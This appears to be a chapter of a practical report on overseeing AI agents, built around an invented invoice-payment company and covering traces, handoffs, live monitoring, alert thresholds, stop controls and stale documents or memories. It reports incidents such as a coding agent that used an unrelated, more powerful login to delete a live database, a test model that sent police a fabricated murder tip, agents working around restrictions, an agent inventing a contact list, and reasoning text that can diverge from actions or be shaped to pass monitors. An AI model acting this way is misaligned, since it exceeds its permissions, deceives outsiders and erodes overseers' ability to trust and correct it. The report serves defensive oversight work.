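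Software should fill in the first screen from the trace by fixed rules, because a language model's summary, though smoother, might leave out the one odd step that mattered. The right amount of detail depends on the reader. A clerk checking 100 payments may never need the third layer, while a fraud investigator may spend a day reading it.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the way a run is presented makes a large difference to how well people can judge it. In an experiment, twenty people who regularly use AI agents judged whether finished runs had succeeded. In some sessions they had the chat, a list of completed steps and the output. In others they also had a diagram of the run, in which they could open each step to see its inputs and outputs. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and in 7 of 23 without it.

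However, every run contained an error. A participant who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score, so the experiment can't show whether the diagram also causes false alarms. The diagram also added both structure and detail, so it's hard to say which of the two helped.

The differences between tasks are more useful for designing a record. The diagram helped most when the error changed the route that data took. In one run, two groups of news articles went to each other's destinations. Five of six people with the diagram noticed, compared with one of six without it. The diagram helped much less when an agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European, because the steps were all in order and only the content was wrong.

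In the hardest error, an agent opened a list of existing customer reviews but never used it to filter out duplicates. Only two of six people noticed with the diagram, and nobody did without it. Similarly, a trace of an invoice check may show that the agent opened the contract even though the price it compared came from somewhere else, so the record has to connect each important figure to its source.

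Reviewers who compared sources, such as the instruction and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who only looked at the output were right in 1 of 10. The difference may arise because careful people are more likely to compare sources. But a first screen that shows "instruction: check against contract" next to "checked against: October invoice" makes the comparison almost unavoidable.

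### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the company replaces the invoice agent with three: one reads invoices, one checks contracts and one prepares payments. No single agent's log then contains the whole story. Reid and colleagues propose that each handoff carry a form that people can read, so that an overseer can follow the work without opening the data the agents exchange. It would state the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the task and the relevant context. For the cleaning invoice, it could look like this:

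| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Pay valid invoices on time |
| From | Contract checker, copy 2 |
| To | Payment agent, copy 1 |
| Task | Prepare payment for invoice 2291 |
| Context | Contract unreadable; price matches October invoice |

The context line is the most important line on the form but also the least reliable, because the sending agent would normally write it. If that agent wrote "price verified", neither the payment agent nor a person who read only the form would have reason to doubt it. The company should require a link to evidence for every claim in that line and have software fill in the names of the agents.

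Reid and colleagues describe how an unsupported claim spread among four agents organising an event in mid-2025. The agents had their own computers and a shared file system. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, a Claude Sonnet model, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The researchers suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have distinguished this file from a real contact list.

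Even good handoff records won't always show which agent was at fault because, as Reid and colleagues point out, harm can result from many steps that were each reasonable. The invoice reader might round a figure, the contract checker might accept small differences, and the payment agent might rely on both results. The company can then conclude only that the three agents together caused the overpayment, and its owner of record for the whole process is accountable for it.

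### Whether the agent's explanation counts as evidence

Many agents produce text about their own reasoning. Dayos, which automates IT tickets, has its agent record a chain of reasoning and a confidence score for every ticket it closes by itself, and a reviewer reads a selection every two weeks. Workday's recruiting agent gives reasons with its recommendations, including the data it considered and any uncertainty. Both examples come from IMDA. Such text is much easier to read than a list of tool calls, so reviewers will be tempted to rely on it.

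An agent's own explanation of its actions is weak evidence of why it acted. Passi and Singh write that these explanations are often inaccurate, incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and cite *Thoughts without Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Manuvinakurike and colleagues that examines such explanations in systems of agents. They conclude that asking an agent to narrate its actions is a poor substitute for an audit and may do harm. Reid and colleagues, writing in August 2026, consider it well established that a model's reasoning text can suggest one plan while the model acts on another.

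Reid and colleagues nevertheless call the text a model writes while working, which it uses as a scratch pad, one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions. Passi and Singh mainly criticise explanations that an agent produces after the task, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Reid and colleagues note that for some tasks the model can't reach the answer without writing certain things down, whereas an explanation requested afterwards plays no part in reaching it. A trace should therefore record when the agent wrote each piece of text and label any explanation written after the task.

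An investigator can use both kinds of statement as leads. If the agent wrote "contract unreadable, last month's invoice will do", she knows which two lines of the trace to check, and she also learns that the instructions don't rule out this shortcut. If it wrote "I compared the price with the contract", that proves nothing until the trace confirms it, so she looks for a successful attempt to open the contract. The sample trace contains only a failed attempt, so the statement is false.

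Reasoning text may also become less informative if developers train agents to score well on it, because an agent could learn to write text that passes the monitor while behaving as before. Reid and colleagues advise keeping safety monitors' scores out of all agent training. A deployer usually can't control this, but it can ask the provider about it.

### Testing whether people can reconstruct a run

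A company can test whether people can follow its records by asking reviewers to explain some finished runs. Reid and colleagues suggest asking what happened and why, what evidence the agents used, and where someone could have intervened. They would measure the reviewers' accuracy and confidence, the time they need to understand the run, and the handoffs they miss.

For the invoice agent, the company might choose 24 runs, half with a known error and half without, so that it can also count false alarms. Someone with plenty of time first works out the right answers from the archive and the bank's records. The reviewers should not have handled those invoices, or they may answer from memory.

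Accuracy needs two measures, and Wu and colleagues used both. Precision is the share of reported steps that really happened, and recall is the share of real steps that the reviewer reported. If a reviewer lists eight steps for the nine-step run above and seven are right, her precision is 88 per cent and her recall 78 per cent. In the experiment, people without the diagram had an average precision of 95 per cent but a recall of only 78 per cent, so they rarely invented a step but often left one out. The diagram raised recall to 94 per cent. Measuring precision alone would have missed most of that improvement.

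Wu and colleagues did not measure how long the reviews took, but a company needs to know this. A record that takes 40 minutes to understand fully is fine for a fraud investigation but useless to a clerk who has three minutes per payment. The company could give half the reviewers the three layers and the other half only the full trace, with the same time limit, and compare their scores. It should look closely at confident wrong answers, which suggest that the record is misleading. For example, if several reviewers report that the agent checked the cleaning firm's contract, the words "contract unreadable" need a more prominent place on the first screen.

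## Watching agents while they run and stopping them

After a bad payment has gone out, people can use the trace to find out why. To stop the payment, a person or a program has to read the trace while the agent is still working and be able to act on it. Live monitoring matters most for work that nobody approves. If the invented company's clerks review the riskiest 100 payments a day, monitoring is the only check on the other 900.

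### From approving to watching

People who use agents heavily seem to drift from approving to watching on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

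According to Anthropic, new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules that make people approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit if regulators took that advice.

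The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* offers a more sceptical interpretation of the same figures, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They still let 91 of every 100 turns run without intervening, and the study can't show whether anyone was watching those turns. The study also reports the two trends separately, so the sessions on full auto-approval may be the ones that nobody watches.

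Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and some people interrupted because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. They are also an unusual group, because the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

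By contrast, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two results don't contradict each other, because interventions per session and interruptions per turn are different measures, but they do make it risky to treat frequent interruption as a sign of good oversight.

All these figures come from one company between late 2025 and early 2026, and mostly from coding. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it. A company can't test a payment this way before making it. In a wider sample of agents built on its models, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent for complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, since the model that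 classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

There is little newer data on how people watch agents run. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, but it is mainly about whether people without coding experience can direct the agent. At the time of the February study, users had to turn off manual approval themselves. Anthropic has since made automatic screening the default, so new users begin with few approval requests, before they have learned how to recognize a run that is going wrong.

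### How much time there is to react

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and its backup at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to run their bookings. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident, drawing on an interview with the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It found another login with far wider powers in an unrelated file and used it, without being prompted for confirmation, to delete what turned out to be live data.

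The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane was watching from his computer. He realised something was wrong when text messages started arriving because systems were going down. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the outage at 30 hours.

A person reading 240 words a minute can read only 36 words in nine seconds, so even a well-designed alert would not have saved the database. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway, which hosted the data, recovered it and changed how deletion works. People using Railway's dashboard could already undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the interface that programs use deleted data immediately. Deletions made through either one can now be undone for 48 hours.

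Monitoring can prevent permanent harm only if:

time to notice + time to respond < time until nobody can undo the action

Companies tend to work on reducing the time it takes to notice and stop an agent, with faster alerts and more reviewers. Railway increased the time before an action becomes irreversible, from zero to two days. The invented company has a similar delay, because a payment that the agent prepares at 09:14 doesn't leave until 16:00. If an alert arrives at 09:15, a clerk has almost seven hours to stop the payment. If the company switched to instant payments, she would get the same alert after the money had gone. The delay must also apply to the route the agent uses, which was not the case at Railway before the change.

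The second incident caused hardly any damage but took far longer to discover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which its Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. In one automated test, a model had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip, presenting itself as a possible witness.

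An Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then because their website had marked it as spam. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The police called the delay unacceptable and said their own safeguards did not make the matter less serious.

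The false tip to Philadelphia police led to no outage or complaint and broke no explicit rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, among other things, but did not ban submitting forms. A monitor that checked the agent against that list would also have missed the tip.

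It is better to start by listing what the agent is expected to send to outsiders and flagging everything else. The invoice agent should send only payments and a few kinds of email to suppliers. If it fills in a form on a supplier's website, someone should hear about it that day, even if the form is harmless. The company should also decide in advance who tells an outsider about a mistake that affects them, and how soon. One working day would be a reasonable limit for a wrong payment or a false statement.

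### What to watch at each layer

IMDA recommends monitoring an agent at several layers so that an alert also helps locate the fault. The layers it names are the exchange between user and agent, the agent's use of tools, and the model's reasoning.

The useful signs in conversations between users and the agent are requests outside the agent's job and repeated corrections from users. If three buyers reply "wrong supplier" in one morning, the company has probably found a fault in the supplier lookup before it shows up in a payment. A request to "pay this today and skip the contract check" should raise an alert even if the agent refuses, because someone may be attempting fraud. Monitoring these conversations doesn't cover the many invoices that the agent handles without talking to anyone.

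The tool layer deserves the most attention because it is where the agent affects the world. IMDA advises prioritizing high-risk activities such as financial transactions and changes to database records. A monitor for the invoice agent would track which files the agent opens, which calls fail, whose login it uses, and which accounts it proposes to pay.

An especially useful pattern to monitor is an agent failing at one attempt and then reaching the same end by another route. Anthropic says most of the behaviour in its October report was of this kind, which it calls "persistence". For example, its models worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee instead of stopping. The PocketOS agent had a login problem and found another login. The invoice agent could not read a contract and used last month's invoice. A monitor can look for this pattern without a list of every possible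 workaround by flagging any payment, deletion or new login that follows a failed or refused step in the same run. This rule will produce false alarms because some workarounds are sensible, such as opening a second copy of a damaged file.

The reasoning layer can give the earliest warning. If the model writes "contract unreadable, last month's invoice will do", a monitor can hold the payment before the agent proposes it. But written reasoning is as unreliable during a run as it is in a finished trace, so reasoning that looks harmless should never cancel an alert from another layer.

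### Thresholds, anomalies and a second model

A fixed threshold is a rule written in advance. IMDA's examples are triggered by an attempt at unauthorised access or by too many repeated tool calls within a set time. The company might hold every payment above €50,000 and raise an alert when the agent opens one file ten times in a minute. Such rules work instantly and cost almost nothing, and anyone can see why they were triggered. But they catch only faults that somebody anticipated, and people can learn to stay below the limits. A supplier who discovers that bills over €10,000 get an extra check can split a €12,000 bill into two of €6,000.

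Anomaly detection doesn't require anyone to foresee specific faults. The software learns from past runs what is normal and flags departures from it, such as a threefold rise in payments to one account. It is bad at catching faults that are already part of the pattern, such as the cleaning firm's long-running overcharge, and would instead flag a correct bill for €11,500. It also tends to flag harmless changes. In the last week of a quarter, when many suppliers bill at once, a simple detector might raise alerts all day.

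The third option is a second model that reads the run and checks whether the steps fit the instruction. It could flag the mismatch between "check the price against the contract" and "compared with the October invoice" even if nobody had written a rule about old invoices. But it is less dependable than a rule. The automatic screen in Claude Code missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Cursor ran its own screen repeatedly to find actions on which its verdict changed, and had to adjust the screen until its answers became more consistent. A second model may also miss the same problems as the first, particularly if both come from the same developer. For example, hidden text in an invoice could mislead both the agent and the monitor.

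For the invoice agent, fixed rules should guard against actions that must never happen, such as a payment to an account that is not on the supplier record. Anomaly detection suits totals and trends, and a second model suits checks that depend on meaning.

The methods can also work in sequence, with a quick one selecting what a slower one reviews. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind, carried out after the event to find out how often the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. A first pass searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. At five minutes per transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 767,000 hours. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about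 and no others as serious.

An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four incidents. It had missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. A company should therefore check which runs its monitor receives before evaluating how well the monitor judges them. The daily count that reveals missing traces can also include the monitor's runs.

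What a search looks for matters just as much. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the police tip. A search for break-ins would not necessarily flag a false statement on a public form.

### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

The invented company gets 20 payments a day wrong, but most of those errors are small. Suppose that only one run in 1,000 has a serious fault, such as sending money to a fraudster. Over ten working days, the company's 10,000 runs would include 10 with a serious fault and 9,990 without one.

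A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the serious faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good runs would catch 9 of the 10 faults. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 good runs, so the clerks would receive about 109 alerts, of which 9 would be real. At five minutes each, the alerts would take about nine hours to review.

The share of alerts that are real is:

(p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

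Here p is the share of runs with a serious fault, c is the share of those faults that the monitor catches, and f is the share of good runs that the monitor wrongly flags. With these figures, about 8 per cent of alerts are real. Because nearly all runs are good, f affects this result far more than c does. For half the alerts to be real, f has to be roughly 0.09 per cent, which is about as low as p.

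The table shows what happens when the monitor changes. All figures are assumed or calculated from assumptions.

| Monitor, over 10,000 runs | Faults caught | False alarms | Real alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% of good runs | 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of good runs | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |
| Wrongly flags 1% of good actions, six per run | 9 | 585 | 1.5% | About 50 hours |
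| 1% monitor, then a second check that passes on 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones | 8 | 10 | 45% | 1.5 hours |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent saves more than seven hours, but the bigger gain is probably that the clerk has a reason to read each alert carefully. Half of her alerts are then real faults, whereas with the first monitor she dismisses about eleven false alarms for each real fault.

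The first monitor would take nine hours over ten working days, or less than an hour a day, which the company could manage. The third would be harder to manage because, although it is just as accurate on each check, it checks all six actions behind an invoice, so a good run has six chances to trigger a false alarm. A vendor that quotes a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent should say whether it means 1 per cent of runs or of actions.

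The second check in the last row works nearly as well as the better monitor but misses about one more fault. Tuning a monitor to raise fewer alerts usually also means missing more faults. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent but the catch rate dropped to 60 per cent, the clerks would have only 16 alerts to review, but four serious faults would get through instead of one.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. If 10 runs in 10,000 warrant an alert, a monitor that never raises one is still 99.9 per cent accurate.

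The company can measure the false-alarm rate by having reviewers mark each alert as real or false. The catch rate is harder to measure, because missed faults produce no alerts to review, and a random check of 100 runs would include a serious fault only about one time in ten. The company can instead run known faults through a test copy of the system. If the monitor catches 45 out of 50, its true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 79 and 96 per cent. The test doesn't measure the catch rate for kinds of fault that nobody thought to include.

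### Giving every alert a response

An alert that only sends an email works only if someone reads it in time. IMDA advises companies to decide beforehand how to respond to each type of alert: schedule a review for minor ones, halt the agent for serious ones until a person has looked, and, for a catastrophic malfunction or a compromised agent, terminate the agent with a fallback in place. The plan for the invoice agent might look like this, with assumed settings.

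| Alert | What the software does at once | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| More price checks than usual rely on old invoices | Adds the cases to a list | An analyst reviews the list on Friday |
| The agent proposes a payment after a failed contract check | Holds that payment | A clerk decides before 16:00 |
| The agent proposes five payments to one new account within an hour | Pauses the agent and holds its unsent payments | The head of accounts investigates within 30 minutes |
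| The agent uses a login that isn't its own | Shuts the agent down and cancels its logins | The security team investigates; clerks take over urgent invoices |

The immediate responses in the middle column matter most when the agent is fast. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors the company's own tests for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking first and alerting a person afterwards could have worked within PocketOS's nine seconds, if the monitor had recognised the deletion as dangerous. The same program would probably have let the police tip through, because that test was supposed to use the internet.

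Strong automatic responses need accurate alerts. With 1,000 invoices a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about ten false alarms. If each one paused the agent for 30 minutes, the company would lose five hours of a working day, and someone would soon switch the monitor off. If each one held a single payment, ten suppliers would wait until the afternoon. The company should therefore save pauses and shutdowns for signs that hardly ever occur when the agent is working properly, and hold individual payments more freely.

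The monitor can also fail. If it crashes while payments continue, the agent runs unmonitored and nobody is alerted. The payment system should require a recent signal from the monitor and hold payments if none arrives. Alerts, like approval requests, also need a named deputy to handle them when the person responsible is unavailable.

### Stopping the agent and carrying on without it

Pausing an agent stops it from taking new actions but keeps its place, so it can continue once a person has cleared the problem. Shutting it down ends the run and removes its access. A pause suits a suspicious series of payments that may have an innocent explanation. If somebody may have taken control of the agent, the company should shut it down, because a paused agent still has working logins.

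Neither operation recalls what the agent has already sent. If it passed 300 payments to the payment system before the alert, they will go out at 16:00 unless the stop command also reaches that system. Other copies of the agent may also be running. The stop control should therefore act directly on the logins and the payment queue rather than rely on the agent to stop itself. The operator needs to see at once which payments have gone out, which are waiting and which the agent only half prepared.

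The company also has to decide who may pause and restart the agent. Any clerk should be able to pause it without asking permission, because a needless pause does much less harm than a delay during a real fraud. Only the head of accounts should be able to restart it, after checking that someone has found the cause and reviewed what the agent did between the fault and the stop. Otherwise the agent may repeat the same mistake.

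Once the agent is stopped, people have to do its urgent work. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to process an invoice by hand. A day's 1,000 invoices would take 167 hours, which is a day's work for about 21 clerks, and the company no longer employs that many. But if only 100 are due within two days, they take about 17 hours, which three clerks can manage in a day. The fallback plan needs a list of invoices sorted by due date, stored somewhere the clerks can open while the agent is down, and a rule for which suppliers can wait.

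A rehearsal will show whether the company can stop the agent and keep working without it. The company can pause the agent on an ordinary morning, leave it off for two hours, and have the clerks process the invoices due that day. It should time how long the pause takes to reach every copy of the agent and count any payments that go out after the command. The rehearsal may also show that the clerks can reach the contract archive only through the agent, which the company should find out before a fraud forces it to pause the agent.

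## Catching outputs that are out of date or do not fit the case

An agent can act on out-of-date information without triggering an alert. Suppose the cleaning firm and the invented company agree to raise the contract price from €11,500 to €11,800 a month from January 2027. The firm bills €11,800 for January. The agent opens the firm's contract, finds the old price of €11,500 and holds the payment as an overcharge. No tool call fails, and nothing in the run looks like a workaround. The agent's explanation is fluent and cites a real contract with the right supplier.

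A stale output was once correct but rests on a source, memory or rule that has since changed. A context-irrelevant output, such as a payment term from another supplier's contract, may be true but does not fit the case. Both are harder to spot than an invented fact, because a reviewer who follows the citation finds the statement in the source. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), which examines AI for legal research, describes how early tools invented court decisions, while newer tools, which retrieve documents from a collection before answering, tend to cite real documents from the wrong period.

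According to Amazon, an engineer in its retail business followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before a meeting about them. Amazon replies that only one incident involved AI tools, and it blames the wide impact on systems that let a user's error spread. Even by Amazon's account, the advice went through an engineer before it affected the live system, and the engineer did not notice that it was wrong.

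### Causes and telltale signs

| Cause | With the invoice agent | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| Expired source | Nobody filed the cleaning firm's new price, so the archive holds only the old contract | The old price's end date has passed, or the supplier disputes the result |
| Index not refreshed | Someone filed the new price on Monday, but the agent searches a copy of the archive from Sunday | A person who searches the archive finds a newer version than the agent cites |
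| Old fact in memory | The agent has stored that a software supplier bills quarterly. The supplier now bills monthly, and the agent rejects its February invoice as a duplicate | The trace shows a memory lookup but no check of the supplier record |
| Earlier output reused as evidence | The agent accepts a price because its own note from October reads "price verified" | The trail of sources ends at the agent's own work |
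| Instruction lost in a long run | At 9:00 the head of accounts writes "pay nothing to the builder until I confirm". At 15:00 the agent pays the builder | Breaches begin partway through a run |
| Right rule, wrong case | The agent flags 20 per cent VAT on an Austrian invoice because the German rate is 19 per cent | The country, customer or contract number in the source differs from the one on the invoice |

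The first two causes look the same to a reviewer but need different fixes. Refreshing the agent's copy every night would fix the second, but the first remains until somebody files the new price. Causes can also combine. If the agent writes "price verified" after reading an old contract, that note may remain long after someone has replaced the contract.

### Cyber Sierra's expired documents

The Singapore company Cyber Sierra encountered both expired sources and reused outputs. Its agent, TracyAI, answers security and compliance questionnaires, which usually contain hundreds of repetitive questions on topics such as data protection and certifications. The agent searches past questionnaires, security policies and a folder of evidence. IMDA reports that it cut a task at a large financial institution based in Hong Kong from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

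Early in development, the team noticed two sources of wrong answers. The document collection contained several versions of the same document, some of them expired. The agent also drew on a previous questionnaire whose answers relied on documents that had since expired. The old questionnaire is more misleading because it seems ideal, with the same question already answered. If last year's answer to "Do you hold a current security certificate?" was yes, the agent could copy it even though the certificate had lapsed.

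The team reorganised the agent's sources and left the agent itself unchanged, although the obvious repair would have been more prompting, such as an instruction to prefer recent documents. It built a graph of how the documents, policies and certifications relate to one another, and added data such as version, expiry date, location and topic. Fixed rules now use this data to select current and relevant documents for the agent. The links presumably matter most for old questionnaires, since an answer that depends on a certificate should expire with it.

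Cyber Sierra also had the agent review its own answers, using a second language model as judge and several automatic scores. If an answer still fails after three attempts, the run ends. But the judge checks whether an answer fits the evidence the agent retrieved, so an answer based on an expired certificate could pass. IMDA gives no error rates from before or after the change, so it is unclear how much the graph helped.

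### How often to refresh the agent's copy

Many agents search an index, which is a searchable copy of the documents. Software updates the copy at intervals, and between updates it gradually goes out of date.

Suppose that each document changes at random at an average rate r, and that software refreshes the index every T days. The chance that a document has not changed t days after a refresh is e^(−rt). The average of this over the whole interval is (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT), so the average stale share is:

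1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

If each document changes once every 90 days, r is 1/90. The last column of the table is for an answer that draws on five documents. With a monthly refresh, the value in that column is 1 − 0.85^5, or 56 per cent.

| Refresh | Average stale share | Chance that at least one of five documents is stale |
|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 37% | 90% |
| Every 30 days | 15% | 56% |
| Every 7 days | 4% | 18% |
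| Daily | 0.6% | 3% |

When the refresh interval is much shorter than the average time between changes, the share of records that are out of date is roughly half the interval divided by that average time. If supplier contracts change once a year and each invoice depends on one contract, a monthly refresh leaves about 4 per cent out of date. The invoice agent would then check about 40 invoices a day against an old contract. A daily refresh would reduce that to one or two.

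The formula assumes that all documents change equally often and at random times, and that every refresh picks up every change. But real changes cluster. If many contracts get new prices on 1 January, just after a monthly refresh on 31 December, the index will hold the old prices for most of January.

The calculation for five documents also assumes that they go stale independently, which isn't quite true if software refreshes the whole index on the same night. The chance of a stale document is then close to zero the next morning and 81 per cent just before the next refresh, and it averages 51 per cent. None of these figures is an error rate, because a change to a contract may not affect the clause the agent uses.

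A company can avoid most of this by updating the index whenever somebody files or replaces a document. The scheduled refresh then catches any updates that failed.

### Testing validity before the agent reads

Each document should include the dates between which it applies and a link to any replacement. Software can then remove expired documents before the model sees them. This is much more reliable than having the model infer from a date at the top of the page whether a document has expired.

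In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose correct answers had changed. They asked models the questions without any documents, then added one outdated document and counted how many correct answers turned wrong. This happened to 30 per cent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 per cent of a Qwen model's. When they also prompted the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66 and 75 per cent. Those percentages come from only about 50 questions per model, but 74 of the stronger GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers also turned wrong.

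Companies often tell their agents to rely on company documents because facts like the cleaning firm's price aren't in a model's training data. The invoice agent therefore has no correct price of its own to check the contract against, so it will probably follow an outdated contract nearly every time.

In another experiment with 50 of these questions, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and changed only the question's date, from before the rule ended to after. The dates alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt included the rule's end date, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model did so in 47, or in all 50 when the end date appeared in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

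Dates helped much more in *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), a test built on facts that change, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A search that ranks statements by their similarity to the question put an outdated version first 53 per cent of the time, because the old and new statements match about equally well. Murshed then compared two stores that returned the same statement first for all 468 questions. One also returned older versions below it, while the other had removed them. Without dates, one model answered 98 per cent of questions correctly when the older versions were removed and 33 per cent when they were included. A second model scored 98 and 68 per cent. With the year shown beside each statement, the first model scored 98 per cent from both stores, and the second model's gap shrank to less than two percentage points.

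The two results probably differ because Murshed's models usually saw the old and new statements together and could choose between them by year. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, the model saw only the old document, and a publication date doesn't show when a rule ended. A company has the same problem if its archive lacks the cleaning firm's new price, but it could still tell that the old price had lapsed if that price had an expiry date.

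Preferring the newest document is a weaker remedy. Ahmed and colleagues tried ranking recent documents higher. When the dates were accurate, the share of answers turned wrong fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The ranking helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make it favour the outdated document. The newest price can also be the wrong one. If the cleaning firm bills in January for work done in December, the old price of €11,500 applies. The software should therefore compare validity dates with when the supplier did the work, not with today's date.

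### The right clause from the wrong contract

Validity dates don't help if the agent picks a current clause from another supplier's contract. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) split 362 non-disclosure agreements into short passages, as most retrieval systems do, and searched for the passages that answered given questions. More than 95 per cent of the passages returned came from the wrong agreement. Such agreements are nearly identical except for details like names and dates, and a 500-character passage often contains neither.

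The researchers then put a summary of about 150 characters at the start of each passage to give it some information about the whole document. This greatly reduced the number of passages retrieved from the wrong documents. A general summary worked better than one designed with legal experts. The researchers tested only the search, not the answers a model would write, and non-disclosure agreements are an unusually hard case. But a company that makes all its suppliers sign the same template would face much the same difficulty.

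*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) reports that a system for answering questions about AI policy sometimes returned passages from the wrong country, because governments reuse each other's terms. The model could then attribute one country's rule to another.

The invoice agent has an advantage over these systems because each invoice should lead to a supplier number. If software limits the search to contracts with that number and rules for the right country, the search can't return a similar clause from elsewhere. This safeguard fails when the agent identifies the wrong supplier, so the reviewer's screen should show the name and country on the invoice next to those in the source.

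### Letting memories expire

An agent's memory needs validity rules too, because what it stores often becomes outdated without anyone saying so. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, a user says he cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should then stop suggesting bicycle routes.

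Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models tested, answering 55 per cent of questions correctly. In the easier scenarios, where both remarks concerned the same fact, it recognised 92 per cent of outdated facts when someone asked directly whether they still held. When the question assumed the outdated fact was true, it rejected the false premise only 30 per cent of the time. Overseers ask such questions without noticing. A clerk who writes "since this supplier bills quarterly, is the February invoice a duplicate?" makes the agent more likely to accept her premise.

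Memory software often retrieved the new information but did not use it. LightMem, the best existing product in the test, retrieved the new remark for more than three quarters of the questions with a false premise, but still got 99 per cent of those wrong. When the researchers' own prototype stores a new fact, it also identifies which older facts the new one invalidates. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. The scenarios come from everyday life, so the figures may not apply to invoices, and newer models may do better.

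Marking an old fact as invalid helps only if the search uses the mark. Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory product, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search did not use the marks. That search put the current fact first only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when the search used them. A buyer can test for this problem in a few minutes by telling the agent a fact, changing it, and asking about it.

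Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, a framework for evaluating company agents, recommends that memory have a time limit, a defined scope and a known source, and that the company be able to revoke it. For the invoice agent, the rules might be:

- **Prices and bank details:** never use from memory; look them up for every invoice.
- **A supplier's billing pattern:** check again after 90 days, or as soon as the supplier record changes.
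- **An exception that a clerk allowed:** ends with the invoice for which she allowed it.
- **The agent's own conclusions:** expire with the documents behind them.

The last rule works only if the agent stores what each conclusion depends on. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a memory system that links each memory to the evidence behind it and, when that evidence changes, updates the status of everything that depends on it.

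Expired memories should be marked as expired and kept in the archive, because an investigator may need to know what information the agent had at an earlier date. Deletion can also go wrong. When Murshed let a small model edit or delete stored facts as new ones arrived, later searches found no version of 13 per cent of the facts.

### Keeping instructions through a long run

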